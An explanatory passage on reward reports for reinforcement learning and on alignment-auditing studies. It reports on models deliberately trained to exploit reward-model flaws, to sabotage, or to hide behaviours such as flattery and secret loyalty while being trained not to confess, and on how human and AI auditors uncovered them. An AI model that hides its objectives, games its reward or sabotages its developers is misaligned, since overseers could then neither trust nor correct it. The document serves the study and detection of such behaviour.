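*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a public document that developers update as a system changes. Its six parts cover basic details, the purpose of the optimisation, the people it affects, implementation, evaluation and maintenance. Developers explain how they scaled the terms of the reward, which measures they monitor but leave out of the reward, and which events would trigger a review. A changelog records each update and the reason for it. The examples include a report on MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system.

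For an evolved reward, people could answer the question about scaling by saying that population-based training (PBT) set the weights according to match results, but this is useful only with the mutation rules and the log attached. They could record changes to the events or the fitness measure in a changelog by hand, but not thousands of mutations.

Writing a reward report mainly requires staff time. The developers write it themselves, so outsiders need some way to check it. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) names certification of systems in particular fields as the long-term aim and lists trade regulators among the intended readers.

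### Experiments with hidden objectives

Even with all the reward records, an auditor can't tell from them alone what the policy learned. Researchers have studied how to find a learned goal mostly in language models. They train a model to have a particular objective, then ask people who weren't told the objective to find it.

Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced this kind of audit in 2025. According to *Spilling the Beans* (2025), a paper on training models to report their own objectives, they trained a misaligned model using an exploitable reward model, a network that scores answers in place of a person. The misaligned model learned about flaws in such networks, then learned to exploit some of them. It then showed behaviour it believed the reward model would score highly, even where training had never rewarded that behaviour. Four teams examined the model without knowing its objective,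 and three found it using the model's training data, responses and internal activity. Anthropic has since released an open-source replication of the model.

Later experiments used AI agents to do much of the auditing. Marks, trentbrick and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, report that one agent uncovered a model's hidden goal. Another agent, which holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, found 7 of 10 behaviours the researchers had planted.

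*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and two harmless models used as controls. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither control. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing, and five models are too few to give a reliable error rate.

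*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test and a harder one. The researchers built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. Half learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

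The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. Its success rate rose to 58.0% with the best extra tool, which used a helper model to write many varied passages for the target to continue. With this tool, it succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents, which implies only about 31% on models trained on conversations. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger model might do better.

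Some tools revealed useful clues in separate tests but didn't help the investigator, because it seldom used them, couldn't tell the clues from noise, or drew the wrong conclusion.

#### How far this applies to game agents

A Capture the Flag agent can't answer questions or continue a passage of text, so the most successful tools in AuditBench don't apply to it. It also learned by acting, which is closer to learning from example conversations than from documents, and the AuditBench models trained on conversations were harder to audit. But nobody trained the agent to hide anything, and an auditor can run it through thousands of simulated situations.

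The 2025 model also shows that inspecting a reward is not enough to predict everything a trained system will do. An auditor who knew exactly which answers the model's training had rewarded would still have missed the unrewarded behaviour it later showed.

The design of these experiments is easier to apply to evolved rewards than their tools are. Researchers could train several populations in a small game and, in some of them, secretly reward agents for something irrelevant, such as visiting red rooms. One group of auditors would receive the reward log without that entry, a second would receive only the trained agents, and a third would receive both. Comparing how often each group detected the secret reward would show how much a log helps when it leaves out part of what the agents learned. No one seems to have published such a test for agents with evolved rewards.
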